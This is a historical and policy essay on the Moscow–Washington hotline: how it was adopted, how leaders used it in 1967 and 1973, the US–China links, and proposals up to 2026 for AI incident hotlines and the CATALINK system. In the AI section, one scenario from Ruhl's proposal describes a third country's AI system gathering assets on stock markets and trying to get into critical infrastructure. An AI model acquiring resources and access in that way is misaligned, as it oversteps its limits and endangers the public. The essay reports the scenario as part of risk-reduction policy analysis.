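Proposals for a hotline also existed, though no one had worked out the cable, machines or ciphers. According to Kingdon, ideas are more likely to survive if they are technically feasible, affordable and acceptable to the people who must approve them. The hotline easily met the first two conditions, but its acceptability in 1961 is doubtful because the military and the State Department reportedly objected.

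Politics is harder to fit into Kingdon's account, which he based on American health and transport policy, where advocates had to win over one government. The hotline required two governments to change their minds, and neither could see much of the other's politics. Both showed signs of a change after the crisis. Foster (1962), in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, told Kennedy in November that the United States should give "a signal to the Soviets and to the world" when the Geneva talks resumed. Khrushchev wrote in his December letter that the period of acute tension in the Caribbean was over and that the moment was very favourable for ending nuclear tests.

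The role of an advocate is the part of this explanation that fits the hotline least well. Walt Rostow's planners treated the crisis as an opportunity and put a direct line on their list on 26 October, but no known document connects their paper to the one that the delegation submitted in Geneva in December. Gorkin had campaigned for years but had no apparent part in drafting the Geneva paper. The officials who drafted it would be the best candidates for the advocate, but their names are unknown.

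A policy window is easy to identify after a measure has been adopted, so the measures that failed are a better test of the idea. Kingdon thought a success could make the next one in a related field easier, and Stelle hoped for this in August 1963. Tsarapkin also urged the committee to act while conditions were favourable, though mostly on Soviet proposals. NATO's *List of Issues for Possible Negotiation with the East* (1969) still included observation posts and advance notice of military movements among the subjects that might suit early negotiation. The states at the Helsinki conference agreed in 1975 to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops. The Americans and Soviets addressed the risk of accidental war again in agreements of 1971, 1972 and 1987.

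Friedman's remark has the same limit. It explains why governments reach for an existing idea in a crisis, but not why they chose the hotline over observation posts, which had been proposed earlier. A later NATO summary traces this family of measures back to the early 1950s.

### Did the early work make quick adoption possible?

Preparation may explain how the Americans could propose a suitable measure just 45 days after the crisis, and just 16 days after the committee reconvened on 26 November. If the earlier work helped them do this, the later texts should resemble the earlier ones, some of the same people should have been involved both before and after the crisis, and new ideas should have taken noticeably longer to get through the government.

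The texts do look like members of one family:

| Date | Wording | Who would be connected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 1961 | A commission to study "failure of communication" | Nobody yet |
| April 1962 | "Rapid and reliable communications" | Heads of government and the United Nations Secretary-General |
| 26 October 1962 | "Direct communication facilities" | American and Soviet command centres |
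| December 1962 | Communications links for use in a crisis | Major capitals |
| June 1963 | A direct communications link | Washington and Moscow |

The title of the December paper includes "failure of communication", a phrase from the 1961 programme. The Americans also kept the treaty outline of April 1962 in circulation after the crisis. The United Nations' *Question of General and Complete Disarmament* (1962) records that their representative sent it to the Acting Secretary-General again on 9 November, twelve days after Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In April 1963, the N.Z. Press Association quoted an American spokesman as saying that the United States had first suggested the hotline nearly a year before. The dates support his claim, which points to the same outline.

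Successive texts described the link more specifically and left out the Secretary-General. In August 1963 Stelle described it as a line "in the first instance" between the two countries, which in theory left room for others. The drafts therefore seem to have supplied the general idea, with the choice of two capitals emerging during the winter and spring.

Some officials also served both before and after the crisis. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's attendance list for a meeting in August 1962 includes Stelle, then serving under Arthur Dean, and his colleague D. E. Mark. Both men appear again in the committee's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Nineteenth Meeting* (1963), from 8 April, three days after the Soviet acceptance. Stelle, the chief American negotiator, signed the agreement in June. He had therefore been on the delegation before the crisis, while both governments'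 communications clauses were before the committee, though these records do not show that he worked on the clauses.

Foster's memorandum best shows how much time an existing proposal could save. His agency circulated papers for the Geneva delegation on 6 November. A group of senior officials discussed his recommendations on the 10th, other agencies commented on two further memoranda, and he finished a final revision around the 20th. Kennedy had given his approval by the 21st. Clearing changes that Foster called relatively slight had taken about two weeks. Communications between heads of government had been official American policy since April, so the officials who wanted a link didn't have to win the whole argument again. If the military and the State Department really had objected in 1961, having that policy in place may have helped these officials more than any technical study.

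Preparation does not explain why the Soviet government accepted the link and not the other measures, because those had been prepared too, some more thoroughly. CIA's *Draft U.S. Position Paper on the Establishment of Observation Posts*, which another agency may have written, runs to 83 pages and explains the government's position on a measure in the April outline. No study of the link on a similar scale is known. If the amount of preparation had decided which measure was adopted, the observation posts should have come first. Preparation probably did bring the link to Geneva some weeks sooner, and without it the December paper might have omitted the link.

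### Was the crisis enough without it?

A sceptic can reply that the idea of a teletype link did not require years of study. The machines already existed, and the engineering came after the political decision. Stelle and Tsarapkin settled the route, the costs and the ciphers within 72 days of their first private meeting. When the crisis began, the idea had been in the American disarmament plan for six months and in the Soviet one for three. Neither government had acted on it, so the crisis seems to have provided the motive. On this view, two alarmed leaders would have set up much the same link by the end of 1963 even if Gorkin and Schelling had never written about the danger.

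If so, one would expect the people who suffered from the slow messages to have urgently asked for a faster line soon afterwards, but there is surprisingly little sign that they did. Foster's memorandum on what the United States should do in Geneva after Cuba does not mention a communications link. He suggested that each country fly 30 medium bombers a month to a neutral country to be destroyed, up to 720 bombers in two years. He also wanted to offer transfers of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses. He left other limited measures to later memoranda, one of which may have covered the link, but the link was not among the measures he put to the president first.

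In his letter of 19 December, a week after the American paper, Khrushchev looked back on the crisis and then wrote at length about seismic stations and inspections. He did not mention the trouble he and Kennedy had had in reaching each other.

Moscow took 114 days to accept the proposal, but the committee's schedule may explain part of the delay. The committee was in recess for 53 of those days, from 21 December to 12 February. It then held 25 full meetings up to 10 April, and spent all or part of 18 of them discussing nuclear tests. Moscow could still have replied through an ambassador if it had been in a hurry.

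The Berlin crisis of 1961 also suggests that a crisis alone was not enough. It was long and dangerous, and Gorkin had already published his letter, but it did not lead to a hotline. The comparison is imperfect because the leaders in 1961 did not have to exchange urgent terms over a single weekend, as they did during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. The hotline seems to have been adopted because the 1962 crisis made the slowness of messages obvious to everyone involved.

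The missile crisis explains the timing better than anything else, especially why the Soviet government stopped insisting on a wider agreement. It explains less well why the two governments chose a hotline, because officials who had just lived through the same crisis could conclude that it was time to scrap bombers.

### Did the leaders mainly want a visible sign?

Another possibility is that both leaders wanted to show that relations were improving, and that the hotline was the least demanding agreement they could sign. Miller calls it the first exception to a stalemate in arms control. The N.Z. Press Association reported in April 1963 that both governments expected the link to reduce tension generally as well as prevent an accidental war. On 15 April, ten days after Moscow accepted the link, Kennedy and Macmillan reminded Khrushchev in a joint letter that they had promised in October to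 make new efforts on disarmament (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963). The White House (1963) announced the June agreement as "a first step".

If leaders had wanted the hotline only as a symbol, they would presumably have publicized the agreement as much as they could. Tsarapkin did praise the agreement in principle. But the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament left it out of the report to the United Nations that it finished on 10 April, five days after the Soviet acceptance, although reporters had expected the report to mention it. The report lists the American working paper, part of which Moscow had accepted, only alongside the Soviet proposals. Perhaps the two co-chairmen, Stelle and Tsarapkin, preferred a bare list of documents to anything they would have to argue over, but the report was the most obvious place to announce a success.

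The tone in Geneva had not improved much either. At the meeting on 8 April, the Czechoslovak delegate accused the Western powers of using the danger of cheating as a pretext for blocking a test ban.

The details of the agreement also suggest that the governments meant to use the line. They arranged a radio backup, spare parts and a way to exchange key tapes through their embassies, none of which a purely symbolic line would have needed. If Washington had wanted only a symbol, the non-aggression pact would have been a grander choice, with the leaders of two alliances promising peace.

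The leaders' wish for a sign of progress probably helped the hotline's adoption, particularly in Moscow, where Khrushchev had wanted a test ban by New Year and had not got one. It also explains why a measure with so little effect on either arsenal received so much ceremony. But the leaders wanted a sign that did not require inspectors, alienate an ally or give the other side an advantage, and very few of the available proposals met those conditions. Miller describes hotlines as a "prudent, low-cost preparation", and a government could want both the preparation and the publicity.

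### The political price in 1964

The hotline still met some political opposition, even though it was only a teletype link and limited no weapons. In July 1964, less than a year after the line opened, the Republican convention that nominated Barry Goldwater for president adopted a platform that attacked it as a concession to communism. The platform counted the line among the ways the Democratic administration had alienated proven allies, and compared the administration's general course with the one that began at Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938.

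The CIA's analysts had expected trouble of this kind in 1961, but from allied governments rather than American voters. The political damage turned out to be small. Kennedy was dead by then, and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, won the election easily. The timing also helped, because opponents could complain about the hotline in a party platform but had never had a chance to vote it down, as they would have with a treaty.

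The Republicans complained that Washington had set up a hotline with an enemy before setting one up with its friends. The administration could have avoided this complaint by including Britain in the spring of 1963, but the proposal would then have lost much of the simplicity that made agreement possible.

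## 1963–2026: How the line was used and what it achieved

Accounts differ on when the leaders first used the hotline. Taylor and Bean date the first "official" use to the aftermath of Kennedy's assassination in November 1963 but don't describe a message. According to The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*, a page on a website about an American ship attacked in 1967, the two governments used the line only for New Year's greetings until 5 June 1967. The State Department's historians call the Soviet message of that morning the "first substantive message" on the line. Most of the disagreement is about whether to count courtesies or only the leaders' exchanges in a crisis, which began in 1967.

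### The Six-Day War of 1967

In May 1967 Egypt, which the Soviet Union armed, expelled United Nations troops from the Sinai Peninsula and closed the Straits of Tiran, cutting off Israel's access to the Red Sea. Israel considered the closure an act of war. President Johnson and Alexei Kosygin, who had followed Khrushchev as Soviet premier, exchanged letters through their embassies, but Kosygin never answered Johnson's letter of 28 May. Neither man used the hotline in those weeks, though a quick private exchange might have done the most good then, while each government was still working out what the other intended.

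Israel attacked on the morning of 5 June. According to Simon and Simon's 2017 article on the war, Kosygin left a meeting of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, and went to the Soviet terminal in the basement of a government building. His message left at 7:47 a.m. Washington time and reached the Pentagon at 7:59. Robert McNamara, still Secretary of Defense, had already telephoned Johnson at 7:57, according to the LBJ Library's *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ, 6/5/67, 7.47 AM*. Kosygin asked several times whether the president was at the other end. Johnson was not, because the American terminal was in the Pentagon. McNamara apparently hadn't known this either, and had the line extended to the White House.

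The two leaders exchanged 19 messages in six days. Miller's figure of twenty includes a copy of a telegram from Rusk to the Soviet foreign minister, which the Americans sent over the line before Johnson arrived.

| Date | Messages between the leaders | Main subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 June | 2 | The wish of both to end the fighting |
| 6 June | 4 | Terms for a ceasefire, Soviet press reports, the resolution agreed in New York |
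| 7 June | 2 | Whether the armies were observing the ceasefire |
| 8 June | 5 | Israeli violations, the attack on the USS *Liberty* |
| 9 June | 0 | |
| 10 June | 6 | A Soviet threat of military action, the end of the fighting in Syria |

Kosygin opened every exchange except the one about the *Liberty*. Messages averaged 99 words from Moscow and 167 from Washington, short enough for the original teletype to print in two or three minutes. Staff took longer to translate and send them. Kosygin's message of 8 June is marked 9:48 a.m. in Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*, a reprint of State Department documents, and a rough translation was ready at 10:28. Johnson approved a second *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* at 7:45 p.m. on 6 June, and it went out at 8:23. On 10 June, when more was at stake, operators sent one of Johnson's messages eight minutes after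 he approved it, according to the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*.

So a leader could read the other's message within about an hour, whereas Khrushchev's long letter of 1962 had taken eleven and a half hours. But a government could easily waste the time the line saved. Simon and Simon think the Politburo had settled the terms of Kosygin's message of 6 June by 3 a.m. Moscow time, but the message did not go out until ten hours later.

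### What the messages of 1967 settled

The leaders did not negotiate the ceasefire over the hotline. On 6 June Kosygin asked for an immediate ceasefire and a withdrawal behind the old armistice lines. Johnson replied five hours later, complaining about the Soviet press and insisting on free passage through the straits. The exchange repeated the deadlock that their ambassadors at the United Nations, Nikolai Fedorenko and Arthur Goldberg, had already reached. By the time Johnson's reply arrived in Moscow, the ambassadors were meeting again, and Goldberg had to tell Fedorenko what it contained. A Soviet deputy foreign minister then telephoned New York on an open line, ignoring the usual security, to say that new instructions were coming.

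The ambassadors agreed on a simple ceasefire that afternoon. Johnson already knew about it when Kosygin told him over the hotline, forty-five minutes after Fedorenko had confirmed Moscow's approval.

Simon and Simon conclude that the hotline is a poor channel for negotiation. Bargaining by written message is clumsy, and a fast line between leaders helps little if their diplomats wait hours for instructions. One day's failed exchange is little evidence for a general rule, but the rule fits the events of 1973, when the ceasefire text came from a face-to-face meeting in Moscow.

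The line worked better for facts that the other side could check. Soviet and Egyptian media had accused American aircraft of joining the Israeli attack, and American diplomats had complained with little effect. Johnson repeated the complaint over the hotline, reminding Kosygin that "you know where our carriers are". The Soviet government asked its ships in the Mediterranean, which reported that the Americans had not taken part, and the charge disappeared from the Soviet media. But Kosygin never told Johnson what the ships had reported, so American diplomats went on denying an accusation that Moscow had dropped.

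On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. The ship stayed afloat, although Simon and Simon write that it sank. Johnson told Kosygin what had happened and explained that American forces were heading to the scene only to investigate. Kosygin passed this on to Egypt and told Johnson that he had done so. This is the known use of the line closest to what Schelling had wanted in 1960, because one government explained a sudden military movement before the other could misread it.

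By 10 June Israel had accepted a ceasefire but was still fighting in Syria. Kosygin warned Johnson that unless the fighting stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would take the necessary steps, "including military". CIA director Richard Helms recalled in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* that after Johnson's advisers heard the English translation in the White House, Llewellyn Thompson, the ambassador to Moscow, checked the Russian text to make sure it included the word "military".

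Johnson ordered the Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast but kept threats out of his messages. He told Kosygin that Israel was about to stop and did not intend to occupy Damascus. He also asked for help reaching Syria's government, since the United States no longer had an embassy there. Kosygin answered that Johnson's information about an Israeli halt was wrong, but he did contact Damascus. The leaders exchanged six messages in little more than three hours, and the fighting ended. Thompson later said in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* that the crisis showed how important it was for the president to keep his cool.

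It is hard to say how much of this the hotline achieved. McNamara emphasised the fleet as a signal of American determination, but Simon and Simon cite a study that found the order went out too late to influence Moscow. Miller notes that Israel had by then captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop anyway. He also thinks the hotline intensified the crisis at one critical moment, because it carried Kosygin's threat. But Kosygin could have made the same threat through an embassy, and a threat with a deadline of a few hours would have been more dangerous if it had arrived more slowly.

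The hotline's speed could also force leaders to decide before intelligence reached them. Boris Sedov, a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington, had instructions that day to find out over lunch how the Americans would react if the Soviet Union intervened, but the lunch came too late to affect events. If the morning's exchange had gone badly, Soviet leaders would have had to decide without the answer.

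### The Yom Kippur War of 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. By then President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had met twice and exchanged dozens of letters. *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* (Simon and Simon, 2020) counts 30 messages between the two leaders that October, only eight of them sent over the hotline. Just before the war, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger suggested that Soviet Ambassador Dobrynin contact Moscow over the hotline. Dobrynin instead telephoned through the White House switchboard.

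Kissinger and Brezhnev agreed on a ceasefire text in Moscow on 21 October, and the Security Council approved it the next day. Israel kept fighting. On 23 October Brezhnev used the hotline for the first time in the war, complaining of Israeli "treachery" and hinting that Washington knew the reason. Nixon accepted responsibility for Israel's actions, promised to protect the settlement and agreed to a second resolution. The leaders exchanged five hotline messages that day.

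Brezhnev did not use the hotline to send the gravest message of the war. On 24 October 1973, with an Egyptian army surrounded and the fighting still going on, he proposed sending a joint Soviet-American force and said that the Soviet Union might otherwise act alone. The United States raised its military alert level to DEFCON 3. Brezhnev waited eight hours for an answer, a delay that was not caused by the technology.

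Late on 26 October Brezhnev used the hotline again. He expressed surprise at the alert and wrote that further delay would raise "the most serious doubt" about American motives. Nixon replied at 1 a.m. on the 27th, blaming Brezhnev for the escalation but promising to keep working for a full ceasefire. Seven hours later Nixon reported that Israel had let a supply convoy through to the surrounded army. As in 1967, the leaders used the line to accuse and press each other and to report what they had persuaded an ally to do.

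The CIA's 1961 draft had imagined a president explaining his own alert to Moscow. In October 1973 the Americans had the hotline and a real alert to explain, but they did not use the line until Brezhnev raised the subject two days later. They probably wanted the alert to worry him, in which case a reassuring explanation would have defeated the purpose.

### Other uses, and some occasions when nobody used it

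Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes during the Cold War in which either side used the hotline. During the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, Kissinger and his aide Alexander Haig drafted a hotline message "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow, as Kissinger put it. President Jimmy Carter used the line in March 1977, when there was no emergency, to try to advance the strategic arms talks. He also claimed to have sent the toughest message of his presidency over it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

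In 2016 President Barack Obama reportedly used the hotline to warn President Vladimir Putin about Russian interference in the American election. Simon and Simon mention this in a footnote that relies on a newspaper report about a "red phone". The two countries had set up a separate line for cyber incidents in 2013, so the warning may not have gone over the leaders' link.

Neither government is known to have used the line to explain a stray weapon or an accidental nuclear explosion, the dangers that first led people to propose it. Taylor and Bean mention two occasions that came close. In 1980 an American intercontinental missile exploded at its base near Damascus, Arkansas, and people later disagreed about whether Washington should have reported it to Moscow over the hotline. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles, and the Soviet military did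 not use the line to check, though it would have had little time to do so.

### Why leaders kept using a line that was no longer faster

Simon and Simon's 2020 article and *Global Nuclear (Back-Up) Hotline* (2021), a proposal for a new link among all the nuclear-armed states, both say that by the late 1960s ordinary diplomatic messages travelled at least as fast as hotline messages. Both cite the same page of Kissinger's memoirs, so they don't confirm each other. But the claim fits what happened in 1973, when the two leaders sent 22 of their 30 messages by other channels. Speed can explain why the hotline was used in 1967, when Soviet messages to New York lagged well behind events, but not why Brezhnev switched to it in 1973.

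Haraldur Egilsson, whose paper Clingendael published, thought that a leader could convey urgency just by activating the line, and he may have been right. The best evidence is the 1967 complaint about American aircraft, which the Americans made both through diplomats and over the hotline. The diplomats got a remark that not everything in the Soviet newspapers was official policy, while the hotline message led to an inquiry among Soviet ships. But Brezhnev's message of 24 October 1973 was as urgent as any in the history of the line, and he sent it by the ordinary route.

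Simon and Simon argued in 2020 that Soviet lies about the missiles in Cuba had discredited the existing diplomatic channels, and that the hotline gave later leaders a way to start afresh. In their account, a leader who uses it acts as if he trusts the other, which encourages the other to do the same. They expect this to work when both leaders see a crisis, keep their messages private and have little personal trust to rely on. The effect is temporary and disappears if the leaders' actions keep contradicting their messages. On this view, Nixon and Brezhnev did not need the hotline until Israel's ceasefire violations had damaged the trust between them.

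This is an interesting idea, but the evidence for it is thin. Both of Simon and Simon's cases ended well, as they acknowledge, and the Soviet records are scarce. They also maintain that acting as if one trusts someone has the same consequences as really trusting him, which makes the theory hard to test. In their 2017 article, they suspected that the Politburo had prepared Kosygin's first message of 1967 before the war and sent it as a diversion, to gain time for the Arab armies. Three years later they treated the same message as the beginning of a trusting exchange. A message that the same scholars have read both ways is weak evidence for either reading. And when Johnson wrote about the carriers, the Soviet government checked with its own ships instead of simply taking his word.

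Egilsson's paper presents prestige as increasingly important, but prestige explains why governments set up hotlines better than it explains why they use them. The United States and India set one up in 2015 although they had no history of military conflict with each other, and an American official described it as a secure line between close partners. But leaders gain little prestige from messages they keep secret. The Soviet government did reveal on 8 June 1967 that the line was in use, presumably to reassure its allies and the public, and the White House confirmed this without giving details.

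The hotline's power to get a leader's attention probably explains more about how it was used than the other readings do. Officials could not easily shelve a hotline message or send a stock reply, because it came from one leader and went straight to the other. This made the line useful for reassurance, threats and complaints about an ally. The need to preserve that attention also explains why leaders rarely used the line, since daily messages would soon have stopped seeming special.

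### The record compared with the fears of 1961

The CIA's analysts had expected Khrushchev to pester the president with calls about reconnaissance flights and military exercises. Neither he nor his successors are known to have done so. Kosygin did take a relaxed view of the line. When Johnson proposed annual summits at their meeting in Glassboro, New Jersey, two weeks after the Six-Day War, Kosygin declined, saying Johnson could use the hotline whenever he wanted to talk. But the known attempts to use it for pressure or ordinary negotiation came from Washington at least as often as from Moscow. The analysts had not considered how their own government might use the line.

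They were right that a leader might not know enough to say anything useful. According to Jewish Virtual Library, Walt Rostow, by 1967 Johnson's national security adviser, recalled asking Clark Clifford to judge who had started the war. He asked at about 8:30 on the first morning, half an hour after Kosygin's message had arrived. Johnson took no position on the question in his first reply, *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*. He agreed that great states had a duty to end the fighting and promised to use his influence.

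The analysts also expected a frightened government to discount general assurances. In 1967 and 1973, American assurances failed because they depended on a third government, a problem that neither the analysts nor Schelling had discussed. Even if Johnson and Nixon were sincere in promising that Israel would stop fighting, they could not make it stop at once, and Moscow could see that the fighting was continuing.

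The CIA had warned that allies would resent a private line between the two great powers. On 6 June 1967 Moscow told Fedorenko to accept a simple ceasefire even if the Arab governments opposed it. In October 1973 Brezhnev promised Nixon that he would not veto a ceasefire resolution, despite Egyptian objections. The great powers were deciding matters over their allies' heads, but they did it through ambassadors and letters, and would presumably have done the same without a hotline.

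### Agreed triggers, naval rules and new equipment

The memorandum of 1963 had left each leader to decide what counted as an emergency. On 30 September 1971 the two governments signed an agreement on nuclear accidents that named the first specific occasions for using the hotline. These were accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incidents involving nuclear weapons, and activities the other side might misunderstand, such as missile launches. This brought the line much closer to the purpose Schelling had described in 1960. Some doubt remained, as the disagreement over the Arkansas explosion nine years later shows.

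The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with warships and aircraft operating close to each other. It gave the navies a way to resolve collisions and dangerous manoeuvres themselves, before these grew into a crisis that required the leaders to step in. The hotline was little use for such incidents because the leaders could not deal with every near miss.

William Ury, an American writer on negotiation, proposed in 1985 that the two countries also set up a joint centre for controlling crises. In 1987 they instead established Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one in the Ministry of Defence. Their staff work round the clock, below the level of the leaders, and exchange the notifications that arms control agreements require. Unlike the hotline, the centres give both sides regular practice in sending and reading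 messages about military matters.

These agreements were a modest result for 24 years. Schelling complained in 1984 that the hotline had led to few further preparations for calming a crisis. His complaint is still broadly right, although the centres came three years later.

The governments replaced the equipment several times:

| Agreed | New equipment | In service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1971 | Two satellite circuits, with several terminals in each country | January 1978 |
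| 1984 | Facsimile machines, which replaced the teletype | By 1986 |
| 2007 | A computer network for email, with chat between operators | January 2008 |

The circuit and terminal counts come from Atomic Archive, and most of the dates come from Miller. The satellite link took more than six years to enter service, far longer than the original line did. Some accounts date it to 1971, the year of the agreement.

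The upgrades did not make the line able to survive a nuclear war. A Harvard group warned in 1983 that it might not survive anything beyond the most limited nuclear exchange, and Desmond Ball, a scholar of nuclear command systems, reached a similar conclusion in 1991. The hotline is therefore probably least reliable for ending a war, one of the uses Schelling had in mind.

Miller wrote in October 2020 that the line had operated continuously since 1963. In 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine, Taylor and Bean still described the computer network as the current system. These accounts show that the link existed, but not that the leaders were using it or that it has stayed in good working order since.

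### Unanswered calls between Washington and Beijing

American officials considered a hotline with China in March 1971, as they prepared for President Nixon's opening to Beijing. A staff memorandum that Miller quotes argued that the Chinese "could easily accept this proposal" because it carried no other political conditions. Washington already had a working model in the Moscow hotline, so the proposal needed little further preparation, but the two governments did not agree on a line between their leaders until 1998.

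A separate telephone line between the American and Chinese defence ministries followed in April 2008. The Chinese ministry had long resisted it and signalled willingness to accept it only in 2007. An American call goes first to a telecommunications office in Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing, where officials can decide whether to pass it on and to whom. The two governments added a line for space activities in 2015 and one for cyber incidents in 2016.

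Several American attempts to use the military lines have failed. By 2013 China had twice cut off the link between the ministries for long periods in protest at American actions. Kurt Campbell, the White House coordinator for the Indo-Pacific, said in May 2021 that the couple of times the Americans had used the hotline, it had "just rung in an empty room for hours upon hours". In February 2023, during the dispute over a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defence Minister Wei Fenghe declined a call from Lloyd Austin, the American Secretary of Defense. Military communication resumed only after President Joe Biden met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping that November.

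The equipment did not fail in these cases. Taylor and Bean cite American diplomats who think China avoids hotlines to keep its opponents uncertain. If so, Chinese officials value the uncertainty that the Moscow line was meant to reduce. Refusing a call also lets a government protest with almost no harm to itself, as long as the crisis is mild. According to *Global Nuclear (Back-Up) Hotline*, the Indian prime minister also did not answer a call from his Pakistani counterpart during the 2019 crisis, mainly for domestic political reasons.

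The Moscow line is harder to ignore than the Chinese lines, partly because of its design. A teletype message prints whether or not the recipient wants it, while a telephone call fails if nobody picks up. The operators' hourly tests also mean that somebody is always in the room. The political difference may matter more. Kosygin and Brezhnev opened most of the exchanges of 1967 and 1973 because they wanted something from Washington quickly. In the cases known from the American side of the Chinese lines, Washington made the calls, and Beijing apparently saw more advantage in making it wait.

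## 2019–August 2026: Proposals for crisis communication about AI

Researchers began to propose hotlines for artificial intelligence soon after China's defence minister declined a call in February 2023. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) reported on a workshop that OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, held for AI companies, officials and academics. They listed crisis hotlines first among their measures, but took the declined call as a warning that a hotline is useful only if both sides want to talk.

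Shoker and colleagues worried that when software takes part in a military decision, the other side may be unable to tell who or what caused the result. This problem had replaced speed as the main concern. A drone crossing a border looks the same on radar whether it is following an order or malfunctioning. A hotline would let one government ask what happened and the other explain. Later proposals differ mainly in who would ask for the explanation.

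### A link between leaders or defence ministries

In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024), Christian Ruhl, who manages a philanthropic fund for reducing global catastrophic risks, took the 1963 agreement as his model. He wanted Washington and Beijing to set up a dedicated AI line, or at least to agree to discuss AI incidents on their existing lines. In one of his scenarios, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the American military wants to tell the Chinese that whatever the drone is doing is unintended. In another, Beijing learns that an AI system from a third country is gathering assets on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure.

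Ruhl also proposed an agreement on AI incidents modelled on the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. It could require advance notice of major AI training runs and of new AI-enabled military systems. He pointed out that a 2023 executive order already required American companies to tell the government about large training runs. President Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the government would now need another way to learn about those runs.

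In September 2026 Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, he feared that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. A hotline depends on people writing and reading messages, so it could not interrupt an exchange that lasts seconds, but it could help afterwards, when each government is deciding whether the other intended the exchange.

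Jiang takes part in a dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. The participants are not officials, and Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) describes the dialogue as a place to explore issues before governments have settled their positions. Neither government has endorsed his proposal, which, like Ruhl's, leaves much to negotiate.

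### Notification between agencies

A notification channel would start with the lower-level officials who handle AI incidents. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, suggested in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the relevant agencies in each country name AI emergency contact points. She listed events that such communication might cover, including major safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by advanced models, serious AI-enabled cyber events, large failures in critical infrastructure and newly found vulnerabilities.

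Xiao wanted to start with agencies because of an "expertise-authority gap". Companies and universities know most about advanced AI, while governments have the authority to manage a crisis. A president with a direct line would have little to say without engineers to consult. Xiao expected the contact points to grow into a more formal crisis mechanism.

Other Chinese scholars had raised similar ideas in May 2026, around Trump's visit to Beijing. AI Safety in China's newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises several of them. Cai Cuihong of Fudan named incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning as suitable subjects for cooperation, but said that China would not accept risk-assessment frameworks that the United States defined alone. Her condition matters for any notification channel, because the channel would need a definition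 of an incident, and Beijing may object to one simply because Washington wrote it alone.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, contains the most detailed American design. In the proposed dialogue, officials from both countries would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set up procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that have named lead agencies and include technical officials and people from industry. The format comes from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the American and Chinese militaries meet to discuss safety at sea.

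Godek and Elmgren argue that such dialogues last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful. Politics can still stop them. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, recalls that China suspended a series of military dialogues after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. A contact point with its own duty officers might keep operating even if the meetings were suspended.

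### Rules for autonomous systems that meet

Drones and robot ships from rival countries increasingly patrol the same waters. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" to cover encounters between them, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement. It would set rules of behaviour, mainly in the air and at sea, and could include a military hotline for incidents and notice of deployments in disputed areas.

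Horowitz and Scharre's best argument is that a rival can verify compliance by watching what drones do, even though no government will let it inspect their software. Under a rule that autonomous ships never fire first, everyone nearby could see a breach. They wanted rules that were in each side's own interest to keep. They thought a government could even start alone, by announcing that its drones would shoot only if shot at.

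They also gave reasons for doubt. In the First World War, submarines could not follow the old rules for stopping merchant ships without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, so the rules collapsed. In 1998 and 2014, the United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air, but incidents continued.

The proposal attracted some support. In 2020, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, had cited the 1972 agreement as a model that might extend to military AI. According to Ruhl, the American National Security Commission on AI also recommended a version of the idea. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* recounts that the detailed work came later, after Ruhl's fund gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether the proposed agreement was feasible. One participant in a workshop that followed thought people had spent more hours on the subject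 that day than in all the time before it. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) then examined measures for uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific.

### CATALINK

CATALINK, the oldest of these designs, is for nuclear crises. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020), Eric Grosse, a former head of security engineering at Google, proposed the idea at a Stanford workshop in January 2019. Participants in a second workshop that October tested it against crisis scenarios. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, now runs the project. The institute hopes that all nine nuclear-armed states will join, although any two could use the system by themselves.

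Representatives of two governments would first meet in person to exchange encryption keys. In a crisis, a leader or an aide would type a message on a small, simple computer called the Puck, which would encrypt it. A second device, the Broker, would route the message over ordinary networks or over a permanent backup network of relays that uses several radio frequencies, in case a war or a power failure has disabled the ordinary networks. The other government's Puck would decipher the text.

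Each government would build its own devices from published designs, with parts from suppliers it trusts. As in 1963, the machine would contain no secrets, and the two sides would exchange keys beforehand. The backup network is harder, because the member states would have to own and maintain it together.

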